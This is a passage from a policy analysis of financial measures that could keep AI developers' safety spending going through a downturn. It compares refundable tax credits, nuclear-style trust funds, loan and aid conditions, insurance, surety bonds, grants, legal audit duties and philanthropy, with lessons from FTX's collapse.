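Congress could instead pay the credit only on the increase in spending over the previous year. A developer that raised spending from $400m to $420m would get $5m. This would cost the government much less, but it would weaken the incentive. Each extra dollar earns 25 cents this year but raises next year's threshold by a dollar, which can reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. At a 15% discount rate, that leaves a net benefit of about 3 cents.

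A longer comparison period would help some developers. The table shows the credit that each of two developers would get on $350m of spending under four rules. Both spent $400m last year, but one had spent that much for three years and the other had been raising its spending by $100m a year.

| Rule for a 25% credit | After $400m, $400m, $400m | After $200m, $300m, $400m |
|---|---|---|
| All spending counts, with no growth test | $87.5m | $87.5m |
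| All spending counts if it exceeds last year's | $0 | $0 |
| All spending counts if it exceeds the three-year average | $0 | $87.5m |
| Only spending above half the three-year average counts | $37.5m | $50m |

Limiting relief to developers that spend more than their three-year average protects only the one that had been increasing its spending, and only briefly. If that developer spends $350m again the next year, its average will have risen to $350m and it will get no relief.

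The last rule works better in a downturn. Neither developer loses the whole credit because of a modest cut, and each still gains 25 cents for every dollar it restores. Tax officials have experience with the method, because one version of the US research credit already compares spending with a fraction of a multi-year average. The rule also costs the government less than a credit with no growth test: $50m a year instead of $100m at steady spending of $400m.

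A different test would use safety's share of all research spending. Suppose a developer cuts its research budget from $4bn to $3bn and its safety budget from $400m to $350m. Safety's share rises from 10% to nearly 12%, so the developer would keep the credit. The test would reward it for protecting safety better than other research. But a developer that halved both budgets would also keep the credit, and companies would have an incentive to relabel other work as safety.

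Congress could also suspend the growth rule in bad years, but it would have to define a bad year. Accounting losses would be a poor test, since Anthropic reported a huge loss while it was gaining cash. A fall in audited revenue would be harder to manipulate, but that test would miss a downturn in which customers kept buying and only investors stopped investing, which is the kind most likely to hurt safety work at OpenAI.

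### How much extra safety work would a credit buy?

Tax relief increases research in general. According to a Congressional Research Service review cited by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee, early studies found that a 1% fall in the cost of research led companies to do about 1% more of it. Newer studies with better methods put the increase at 2% to 4%. At those higher rates, the US research credit and immediate deduction together raise research spending by an estimated 17% or more.

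The table applies those rates to safety spending to give a rough idea of value for money. It assumes a developer would spend $400m without a credit and that a 25% refundable credit lowers its costs by a quarter. The last two columns show how much extra safety spending each public dollar would buy in the first year.

| Response to a 1% lower cost | New safety spending | Credit on all spending | Credit only above $200m |
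|---|---|---|---|
| 1% more | $500m | $0.80 | $1.33 |
| 2% more | $600m | $1.33 | $2.00 |
| 4% more | $800m | $2.00 | $2.67 |

The first row may be the best guide to safety research. Companies do more research when it is cheaper because research leads to products they can sell. Safety research often produces nothing to sell, and in the worst case the developer might barely respond to the tax relief. The government would then pay $100m a year for work the developer was going to do anyway.

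Tax relief might be worthwhile even if each public dollar produced only 80 cents of extra safety work. The Congressional Research Service found that research typically benefits the economy as a whole two to four times as much as it benefits the company that pays for it. The gap could be wider for safety research, because most of the people harmed in a catastrophe would be outside the company. Published safety research could also help rival developers avoid accidents, so the publication rule is a strength of the Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal.

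A developer could also claim the credit without doing any new safety work. If it relabelled $200m of product research as work on how people and AI systems collaborate, one of the eight areas, it would receive a $50m credit and might pass the growth test. This is hard to police because safety and capability research overlap.

Publication would expose some relabelling of other work as safety research, since outsiders could see what the money had paid for. It would work less well for security research, because a developer could justify heavy redactions. The tax authority could ask technical agencies for help with definitions, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests, but it would still need staff who could tell whether a particular experiment was about safety, and those people could earn far more at a developer. A narrower definition covering only a few kinds of work, such as testing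 for dangerous capabilities, would be easier to enforce but would leave out useful research.

A narrow definition might also exclude much of the work that protects the public. Monitoring a model that customers already use is part of a safety budget, but it is not research. A tax credit limited to research could lead a developer under financial pressure to keep its researchers and cut its monitoring.

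The supply of researchers limits what a credit can achieve in a boom. According to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, Anthropic said in its draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for skilled researchers. If every developer wants the same few hundred people, a 25% credit lets each offer a third more pay at the same cost after tax. The government could then pay for higher salaries instead of more research. If developers were laying off safety researchers in a downturn, a credit would be more likely to retain people who would otherwise leave the field.

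A similar choice is whether the credit should cover computing power. By a rough estimate, Anthropic spends $1.2bn a year on safety work, including $0.7bn on computing. A credit for both salaries and computing would be worth $300m a year. A credit for salaries alone would be worth $125m and would encourage Anthropic to hire researchers without giving them enough chips, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team complained about.

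If all five frontier developers had safety budgets of that size, a 25% credit on all their safety spending would cost $1.5bn a year, which is little for a national government. But some of it would go to Google and Meta, which don't need it, and some to Anthropic, which had well over $200bn in cash after its listing. A cap of, say, $50m per company would limit the waste. It would also remove the incentive at the largest developers, because a company already at the cap would get no further credit for spending more.

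A refundable safety credit would also face political opposition. David Schweikert, the chairman of the Joint Economic Committee, prefers tax credits to direct spending but argues that non-refundable credits are generally better than refundable ones. He also wants a "very high bar" for tax breaks with a narrow purpose, because established companies have often turned them to their own benefit. An AI safety credit might well draw that criticism, since a handful of very large companies would receive most of the money.

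In the committee's own economic model, however, a tax on profits discourages risky research because the government takes a share of the gains when a project succeeds, while an entrepreneur whose venture fails has no profit to deduct the cost from. The committee accepts that refundable credits could correct this, but says they would create other inefficiencies.

### Would a general tax cut protect safety?

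Evidence from workplace injuries suggests that lowering taxes on all companies to help struggling developers would do little for safety.

*Do Corporate Taxes Affect Workplace Safety?* (2018) examines 33 changes in US state corporate tax rates between 2002 and 2011, comparing workplaces in states that changed their rates with those in states that did not. Injury rates rose by 6% in the year after a tax increase. The rise was 9.4% when the study compared only workplaces in neighbouring counties on either side of a state border, which share much the same local economy. Tax cuts had no similar effect, although the average cut was larger than the average increase.

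The difference suggests that companies cut safety spending when taxes rise but spend the tax savings on something else when taxes fall. Injuries rose most at companies with weak unions or a poor safety culture, and at those that had barely met their profit forecasts. Injuries also rose more at companies with high marginal tax rates, which fits the idea that tax changes matter mostly to companies that pay tax. A loss-making AI developer would have even less reason to spend more on safety after a tax cut, because it would receive no money from the cut until it had a taxable profit.

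The 6% figure looks too large to result only from having less cash. The average tax increase was 0.8 percentage points. At a company whose yearly profit equals 10% of its assets, that would cost 0.08% of its assets. Cohn and Wardlaw studied changes in cash that they roughly estimated at 4% of assets, or 50 times as much, and found that injuries changed by only 2% to 3%. States may have raised taxes when local businesses were already in trouble, although the comparison across borders should remove much of that problem. There were only 13 tax increases in 10 states, so a few unusual cases could also have affected the result.

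Cohn and Wardlaw found fewer injuries after the temporary 2004 tax break on foreign profits, which gave some companies a large sum at once. A small permanent cut in the tax rate gives a struggling company far less cash. A refundable safety credit would be closer to the 2004 break, with the advantage that a developer would have to spend money on safety to receive it.

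## What other financial measures could protect safety spending?

The best protection against both a cash shortage and a bankruptcy is a ring-fenced fund, which a developer fills in good years and can lawfully spend only on safety. Legal duties can stop a developer from dropping some tests, but they don't provide any money. Charitable gifts of AI shares lose value in the same market fall that leaves developers short of money.

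A refundable tax credit reaches a developer only after it has spent the money. Four questions help in judging the alternatives:

- Does money arrive when the developer is short of cash?
- Can the developer divert it to other uses?
- Does it add to what the developer would have spent anyway?
- Does it survive if the developer becomes insolvent, meaning that it can't pay its debts?

### How nuclear plants set money aside

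A closed nuclear reactor earns nothing, but its owner still has to dismantle it and clean up the site. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) therefore makes owners arrange funding for this work before a plant starts up. They can use a trust fund or a guarantee from a parent company, and must report on it at least every two years, according to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*.

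A nuclear reactor's owner pays into its decommissioning fund, though many owners recovered the cost from electricity customers. NRC rules require an owner that pays the whole sum in advance to put it in an account separate from its own assets and outside its control. Most owners instead build up the money over the life of the plant and rely on investment returns, according to *NRC's Oversight of Nuclear Power Reactors' Decommissioning Funds Could Be Further Strengthened*, a report by GAO, Congress's auditor.

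The trust for the Fermi 2 reactor in Michigan held $2.09bn at the end of 2024, against a required minimum of $1.38bn, according to the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Operating Power Reactor Licensees* (2025). The NRC projected that it would reach $3.13bn, in 2024 dollars, before dismantling begins. To reach that in about 20 years, the trust would need to grow by only 2% a year after inflation.

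The surplus may be smaller than it looks. The Kleinman Center's *Nuclear Decommissioning* (2020) cites considerable evidence that the NRC's formula understates the cost of decommissioning. It also points out that when a plant closes early, its fund has less time to grow before the money is needed. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found that when plants were sold, prepayment and company guarantees had strengthened the funding, while funds that relied on gradual payments did not always maintain it.

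Trusts have survived an owner's bankruptcy. FirstEnergy Solutions, which owned four reactors in Ohio and Pennsylvania, went bankrupt in 2018 and emerged two years later under a new name. The reactors kept running and their trusts stayed with them. Holtec, which buys and dismantles closed plants, expects that if it ever fails, an independent trustee would still hold the money and a new owner could not divert it without an exemption from the regulator. But Holtec has an interest in reassuring its neighbours, and FirstEnergy Solutions was a working business that creditors wanted to keep alive. Neither example shows what would happen if a fund fell short and nobody wanted the plant, and the Kleinman Center considers it unclear who would pay.

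A trust protects only the money already in it. According to a document hosted by the campaign group Riverkeeper (2011), the NRC has no legal power to make a bankrupt owner keep spending on safety or decommissioning.

Owners can also use a trust for more than its original purpose. The trust for the D.C. Cook plant in Michigan shrank by about $150m between 2015 and 2017, which the company attributed to shifting money towards managing spent fuel, according to Exchange Monitor's *Morning Briefing* (2018). The NRC asked for more information. More recently, owners have set out to restart closed reactors, which raises the question of whether they may spend dismantling money on a plant that will run again. The commission's inspector general (NRC OIG) recommends that any such plant's licence include a condition on the use of the trust.

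### A trust for AI safety

The invented developer from earlier sections receives $50bn in a good year and spends $0.7bn on safety. If it paid 1% of its receipts into a trust, the trust would hold $2bn after four such years, even without investment returns. If a slump forced the developer to halve its safety budget, the trust could replace the missing $0.35bn a year for more than five years. The contributions would only shorten the developer's good-year runway from 24 months to 23.4.

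A crash could come before the trust is fully funded, just as a nuclear plant can close before its trust is. Prepayment avoids this problem, and Anthropic, at least, could afford it. At the roughly estimated $1.2bn a year, two years of its safety work would take about 1% of the cash it had after its listing. OpenAI would find it harder, because it already needs investors to cover its losses.

Making a trust add to safety spending is also harder than protecting the money inside it. Suppose the trust pays $0.35bn and the developer responds by cutting its own safety spending from $0.35bn to nothing. The trust has then saved the developer money without restoring any safety work. It would help if the trust instead matched the developer's safety spending dollar for dollar, up to $0.35bn. The developer would then have to spend $0.35bn of its own to keep its full programme, and would get nothing from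 the trust if it spent nothing. The matching rule would have to lapse in a bankruptcy, when the developer may have no money to match.

Dismantling a reactor is a physical job with an end, so a trustee can tell whether an invoice is for that work. AI safety research is open-ended, and a developer could more easily pass off other work as safety. The trustee would need technical staff, or would have to pay only for things that are easy to identify, such as outside evaluations and the salaries of named teams.

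The closest parallel to the nuclear trusts would be a trust that pays to safeguard a failed developer's models. If a developer went bankrupt, somebody would still have to guard the model weights against theft and watch for misuse of any model that customers were still using. Creditors would want to sell the weights for as much as possible and might see little reason to pay for this work in the meantime. A trust could fund it for months while a court looked for a buyer.

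To protect safety spending, the trust should hold government bonds or similarly low-risk assets, not AI shares. The developer should pay in well before it gets into financial trouble, because US bankruptcy law lets creditors challenge some transfers that a company made in the two years before it failed, and state law can reach further back.

### Conditions attached to loans, shares and public aid

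A loan contract could require a developer to spend a minimum amount on safety, much as contracts already require a minimum net worth. But the lender would enforce the condition only if doing so made repayment more likely. If a developer were running out of cash, its lender might prefer that it cut safety work and save the money for interest payments.

Enforcing a safety condition in a financing agreement could reduce safety spending further. Anthropic warned investors that slow growth could strain its cash and make a default under its financing agreements more likely, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. A safety condition would add another way to default. If a developer broke the condition by cutting its testing to save cash, its lenders could demand early repayment, leaving it even less to spend on tests.

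Some loans to other industries change the interest rate when a borrower meets or misses an environmental target. Missing the target doesn't put the borrower in default, but the sums are usually small. On a $10bn loan, a penalty of 0.1 percentage points costs $10m a year. The invented developer would save $350m by halving its safety budget, so it would pay the penalty.

Investors who buy new shares lose most of their influence over safety once they have paid, unless they pay in stages, as in OpenAI's autumn round. They could then withhold a later payment until outside evaluators confirmed that safety researchers were getting their computing power. The threat would be credible at a developer that needed the money, but carrying it out would leave the developer even shorter of cash. Investors would also have to care enough about safety to risk losing the deal to someone who set fewer conditions.

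Governments can attach conditions to aid in a crisis, when companies have the least power to refuse. In spring 2020, when the pandemic had stopped most air travel, the US Congress offered passenger airlines $25bn towards wages if they laid nobody off before the end of September. The condition protected jobs until it expired, and on October 1 American and United began putting about 32,000 employees on unpaid leave.

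Similar aid to an AI developer could require it to keep its safety staff and give them a fixed amount of computing power. The condition should last until the developer can raise money again, since a fixed end date may come before then. The developer could still fall behind on its other bills, and if it closed, a condition on wages would not protect the safety staff.

### Insurance and bonds

Insurance could protect safety work by paying legal claims that would otherwise use up a developer's cash. Insurers could also protect it by refusing to cover developers that stop testing. But insurance pays for losses after they happen, so it gives a developer no money for safety in an ordinary slump.

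The insurance available to frontier developers is far too small to do much to protect safety spending from large legal claims. OpenAI reportedly has cover of up to $300m for new AI risks, according to the think tank CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to settle a copyright case, which is five times OpenAI's reported cover and more than Anthropic's estimated safety costs for a year. EconoFact reports that Anthropic is using some of its own money for the settlement, though how much is unclear. Both companies had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025). That money would come out of the same cash that pays safety salaries.

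In a prospectus passage quoted in the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic warned that the largest risks might exceed the capacity or expertise of any single insurer, and perhaps of the whole insurance industry. It added that it might be unable to get some kinds of AI cover on reasonable terms, or at all.

Many insurers are also removing AI coverage from the general policies they sell to ordinary businesses. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. CSIS says the main reasons are that insurers can't see how a customer uses AI and that one fault in a popular model could produce thousands of claims at once. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think such worries will prove exaggerated, because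 a market for AI insurance will develop as one did for cyberattacks. CSIS replies that the cyber market took about 20 years to develop.

Some specialist insurers already set safety conditions. One, AIUC, requires customers to meet a standard for AI agents, and outside evaluators check compliance every quarter. A customer whose tests lapse could lose its cover. But these specialist policies cover at most $25m to $50m, too little to influence a frontier developer. A company short of cash can also stop buying insurance unless the law requires it. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio has called for governments to make liability insurance compulsory for AI companies, as it is for nuclear plants.

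CSIS favours a version of the US nuclear liability scheme, which has three layers. Each operator covers the first part of a loss at its own plant, all operators contribute to the next part, and the government provides the third layer. For AI, an industry report that CSIS cites suggests about $500m for the first layer and a shared pool in the low tens of billions for the second.

The second layer could hurt safety budgets if developers paid for it only after an accident, as nuclear operators do. With a $20bn pool and five equal contributors, each would owe $4bn, more than three years of Anthropic's estimated safety costs. The bill would probably arrive just as the accident was scaring away customers and investors. According to the Riverkeeper document, the NRC also can't compel a bankrupt plant owner to contribute. Collecting the pool in advance would avoid both problems, although it would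 tie up a lot of cash.

A surety bond is a promise by a bank or insurer to pay a fixed sum if a company fails to do what it agreed. Nuclear regulators accept such bonds, and the balances in the NRC's *2025 Decommissioning Funding Status Report for Power Reactor Licensees in Decommissioning* (2025) may include them. An AI developer could buy a bond that paid $700m to an independent trustee if the developer abandoned an agreed safety programme or went bankrupt. The developer would have to buy several years of cover while its credit was good, because in a downturn the issuer would raise the price or demand cash as security.

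A company's own guarantee costs less than one from a third party, but it can fail when it is needed. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest US coal companies went bankrupt while holding over $2bn of clean-up obligations backed only by their own finances.

### Grants and public institutes

A grant to an outside laboratory stays out of reach of a developer's managers and creditors. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, runs a fund of this kind called the Alignment Project. The institute says the first round was worth more than £27m, with grants of up to £1m. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. That is an average of about £450,000 each. The UK government has also invited partners to contribute computing power and to invest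 in start-ups working on alignment.

The fund is small next to the developers' own budgets. Even at $1.50 to the pound, £27m would be about $40m, a thirtieth of Anthropic's estimated annual safety costs. OpenAI supplied £5.6m, about a fifth of the total, so part of this outside money depends on a developer's finances. If OpenAI gave nothing to a later round and no other partner replaced that money, the government would have to increase its contribution by a quarter or more to keep the round the same size.

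Governments can borrow in a recession, so they are better placed than donors or developers to increase spending when researchers are losing their jobs. But a public institute would need money available in advance. If a developer laid off 100 safety researchers nine months before the next grant round, many would have taken other work by then.

Outside research also can't replace everything a developer cuts. Academics can study alignment on openly available models, but they can't monitor a private model in use or secure its weights. They may be unable to test a developer's newest model unless the developer agrees or the law requires access. A developer might use public research as a reason to do less itself. Grants are therefore better for retaining researchers and their knowledge than for keeping a struggling company's models safe.

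### When the law makes safety work compulsory

A company short of cash cuts optional spending first, and a legal duty makes some safety work much less optional. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models have applied since August 2025, and the 2026 delay to other parts of its AI Act did not change that. Developers of the most powerful models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The maximum fine is €15m or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, 3% would be about $2bn, well above its estimated yearly spending on safety.

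Illinois and New York now require frontier developers to get third-party audits, according to CSIS. Illinois also requires them to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, under a law signed in July 2026. New York's law, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state licenses the auditors or sets standards for their independence, so a developer under financial pressure could choose a cheap and undemanding auditor.

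A draft federal bill would go further by requiring developers with more than $500m in revenue to hire a government-licensed verifier every six months. Each violation could cost up to $1m a day, or $365m if it lasted all year. A penalty that large is a strong reason to keep paying for an audit, which probably costs far less, but it is about what the invented developer would save by halving its safety budget. The bill would also override state laws on AI model development for three years, so it could remove the duties in Illinois and New York before its own had been shown to work.

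The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, as banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. CSIS answers that verifiers would need a public licence and that state bills bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. Its paper received funding from Fathom, the non-profit that developed the idea. Weil's objection seems most serious in a downturn, when verifiers would also be short of customers.

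These laws mostly require activities and leave the budget to the developer. A company could run every test the law requires and still close a team that studies problems no regulator has thought of yet. It might even reassign that team's staff to the required paperwork. Legislators can also relax or delay requirements when an industry is struggling. Even during a boom, the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems six days before they were due to take effect.

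The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not guarantee a minimum level of safety spending, because it is voluntary. A developer could drop the controls and outside audits it promised in the accord without breaking the law.

### Can philanthropy fill the gap?

Charities linked to AI developers hold assets worth far more than the developers' safety budgets. At the end of 2025, the OpenAI Foundation's shares and rights to shares in OpenAI were worth about $167bn, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation gave about $41m in grants that year, or 0.02% of that sum.

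*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, the shares its employees have pledged and the company's matching gifts were together worth $156bn at a share price of about $95. They were worth $144bn at $87.64 a share and, by the same arithmetic, about $121bn at the November low and $200bn at the record price eight days later.

Anthropic's seven founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares. *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) bases its estimate on the last private share price. At the higher IPO price, the pledge was worth $112bn. The prospectus calls these pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent.

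If the Public Benefit Fund gave away 5% of its $74bn each year, it would spend $3.7bn, three times Anthropic's estimated safety costs. At the same rate, it could still cover those costs after losing half its value.

Timing is a bigger problem. Anthropic's founders may have to wait up to a year after the IPO to sell all their shares, and many employees can't sell or give away most of theirs until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. OpenAI's shares don't trade on a stock market. If a crash came first, donors would have to sell at low prices or wait, just as safety groups were asking for help.

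The Public Benefit Fund also grows in booms. Anthropic's board may add another 2% of the company to it for each 50% rise in value, with the first increase reportedly due at about $124.50 a share. The fund is a wholly owned subsidiary of Anthropic, so it may offer little protection in a bankruptcy. Creditors could try to claim Anthropic's interest in it, and the Anthropic shares it holds would be nearly worthless.

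None of these donors has to spend the money on safety. AI resilience is only one of the OpenAI Foundation's three initial priorities. Anthropic's founders have not decided who will receive their gifts, and charities for global health and animal welfare hope to attract money from the company's staff. Donors who want a dependable reserve for safety research could sell some shares as soon as they are allowed and put the proceeds into safer investments, but they would give up any later rise in the price of the shares they sold.

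### What happened when FTX collapsed

AI safety groups have already lost a major donor in a crash. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and several colleagues launched the FTX Future Fund, which funded AI safety and other causes. It planned to give away at least $100m that year and soon committed more than that. On November 10 its entire staff resigned, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

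Even groups that had received their money could not be sure of keeping it. FTX's bankruptcy managers tried to recover its donations to repay creditors, and the charity group Effective Ventures agreed to return about $27m, equal to everything it received from FTX in 2022. The managers also went to court to get details of $6.5m that FTX gave to the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit.

Open Philanthropy, the other large funder of AI safety, invited applications from groups that had lost grants. But it also paused most new commitments in the areas that included AI safety while it reconsidered its plans. Its main donors made their fortune from Facebook, and shares in Facebook's parent, Meta, lost almost two-thirds of their value that year. Both funders had therefore depended on the prices of technology assets, even though they looked independent of each other.

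FTX also owned a stake in Anthropic, which it had bought for $500m. The bankruptcy managers sold it in 2024 for about $1.3bn. The money went towards paying FTX's creditors, so the safety groups that had counted on FTX for funding did not benefit from the gain.

A donor who gives a research group several years of money upfront protects it much better than one who promises the same amount in yearly instalments. When FTX failed, its grantees had already hired people and made plans based on promised money. The attempts to recover past FTX donations are less relevant here, because fraud made them much more likely. If Anthropic's share price merely fell, nobody could demand that charities return its employees' past gifts.

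### How the measures compare

| Measure | Does money arrive when cash is short? | Can the developer divert it? | Does it add to safety spending? | Does it survive insolvency? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust that the developer fills in advance | Yes, up to its balance | Hard with an independent trustee, though relabelling is a risk | Partly, more with a matching rule | Yes, if paid in early enough |
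| Conditions in loans and share sales | No, and enforcement can worsen the shortage | Depends on the contract | Only if investors insist | Mostly no |
| Conditions on public aid | Yes, if the government acts in time | Depends on monitoring | Yes, while the condition lasts | Mostly no |
| Liability insurance | Only after an insured loss | Payouts go towards claims | Only if cover depends on safety work | Perhaps for victims, rarely for safety staff |
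| Surety bond | If the developer breaks its promise | No, if it pays a trustee | Yes, by making cuts expensive | Yes, if the issuer is sound |
| Grants to outside researchers | Yes, but not to the developer | No | Usually, though the developer may do less | Yes |
| Legal duties | No | They don't provide money | Yes, for the work they name | Weakly |
| Gifts of AI shares | Yes, but they are worth less | Donors choose the cause | Usually, if they go to safety | Yes, once a charity has sold the shares |

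A trust and a legal duty would offset each other's weaknesses. The law could require each developer to fill a trust while it has money, and the trust could then pay for some of the required work when the developer runs out. The nuclear system works roughly this way.

### Should the public pay for this at all?

Public support for safety work can reward companies for risks they chose to create. A developer that knows the government will pay for its tests in a bad year has less reason to save in a good one, and can spend that money on a more capable model. CSIS cites evidence that the US government's backing for terrorism insurance works as a subsidy and has encouraged carelessness. Struggling companies may also buy political favours. Ohio granted a subsidy to two of FirstEnergy Solutions' nuclear plants in 2019, and a court later sent the speaker of the state's House of Representatives to prison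 for taking bribes to pass it.

Most of these measures don't require the public to pay the developers. A compulsory trust uses the developer's own money. A shared insurance pool makes developers pay for one another's accidents, so each has a reason to complain about a careless rival. Grants pay people outside the companies, and much of the benefit goes to the public.

The objection is much harder to answer when a government gives cash to a developer that could fund its own safety work, as Anthropic, Google and Meta could in autumn 2026. It is weaker when a developer has already failed, because by then the shareholders have usually lost most or all of their investment. A government that pays guards and engineers to keep dangerous model weights from being stolen is then mainly protecting everyone else.
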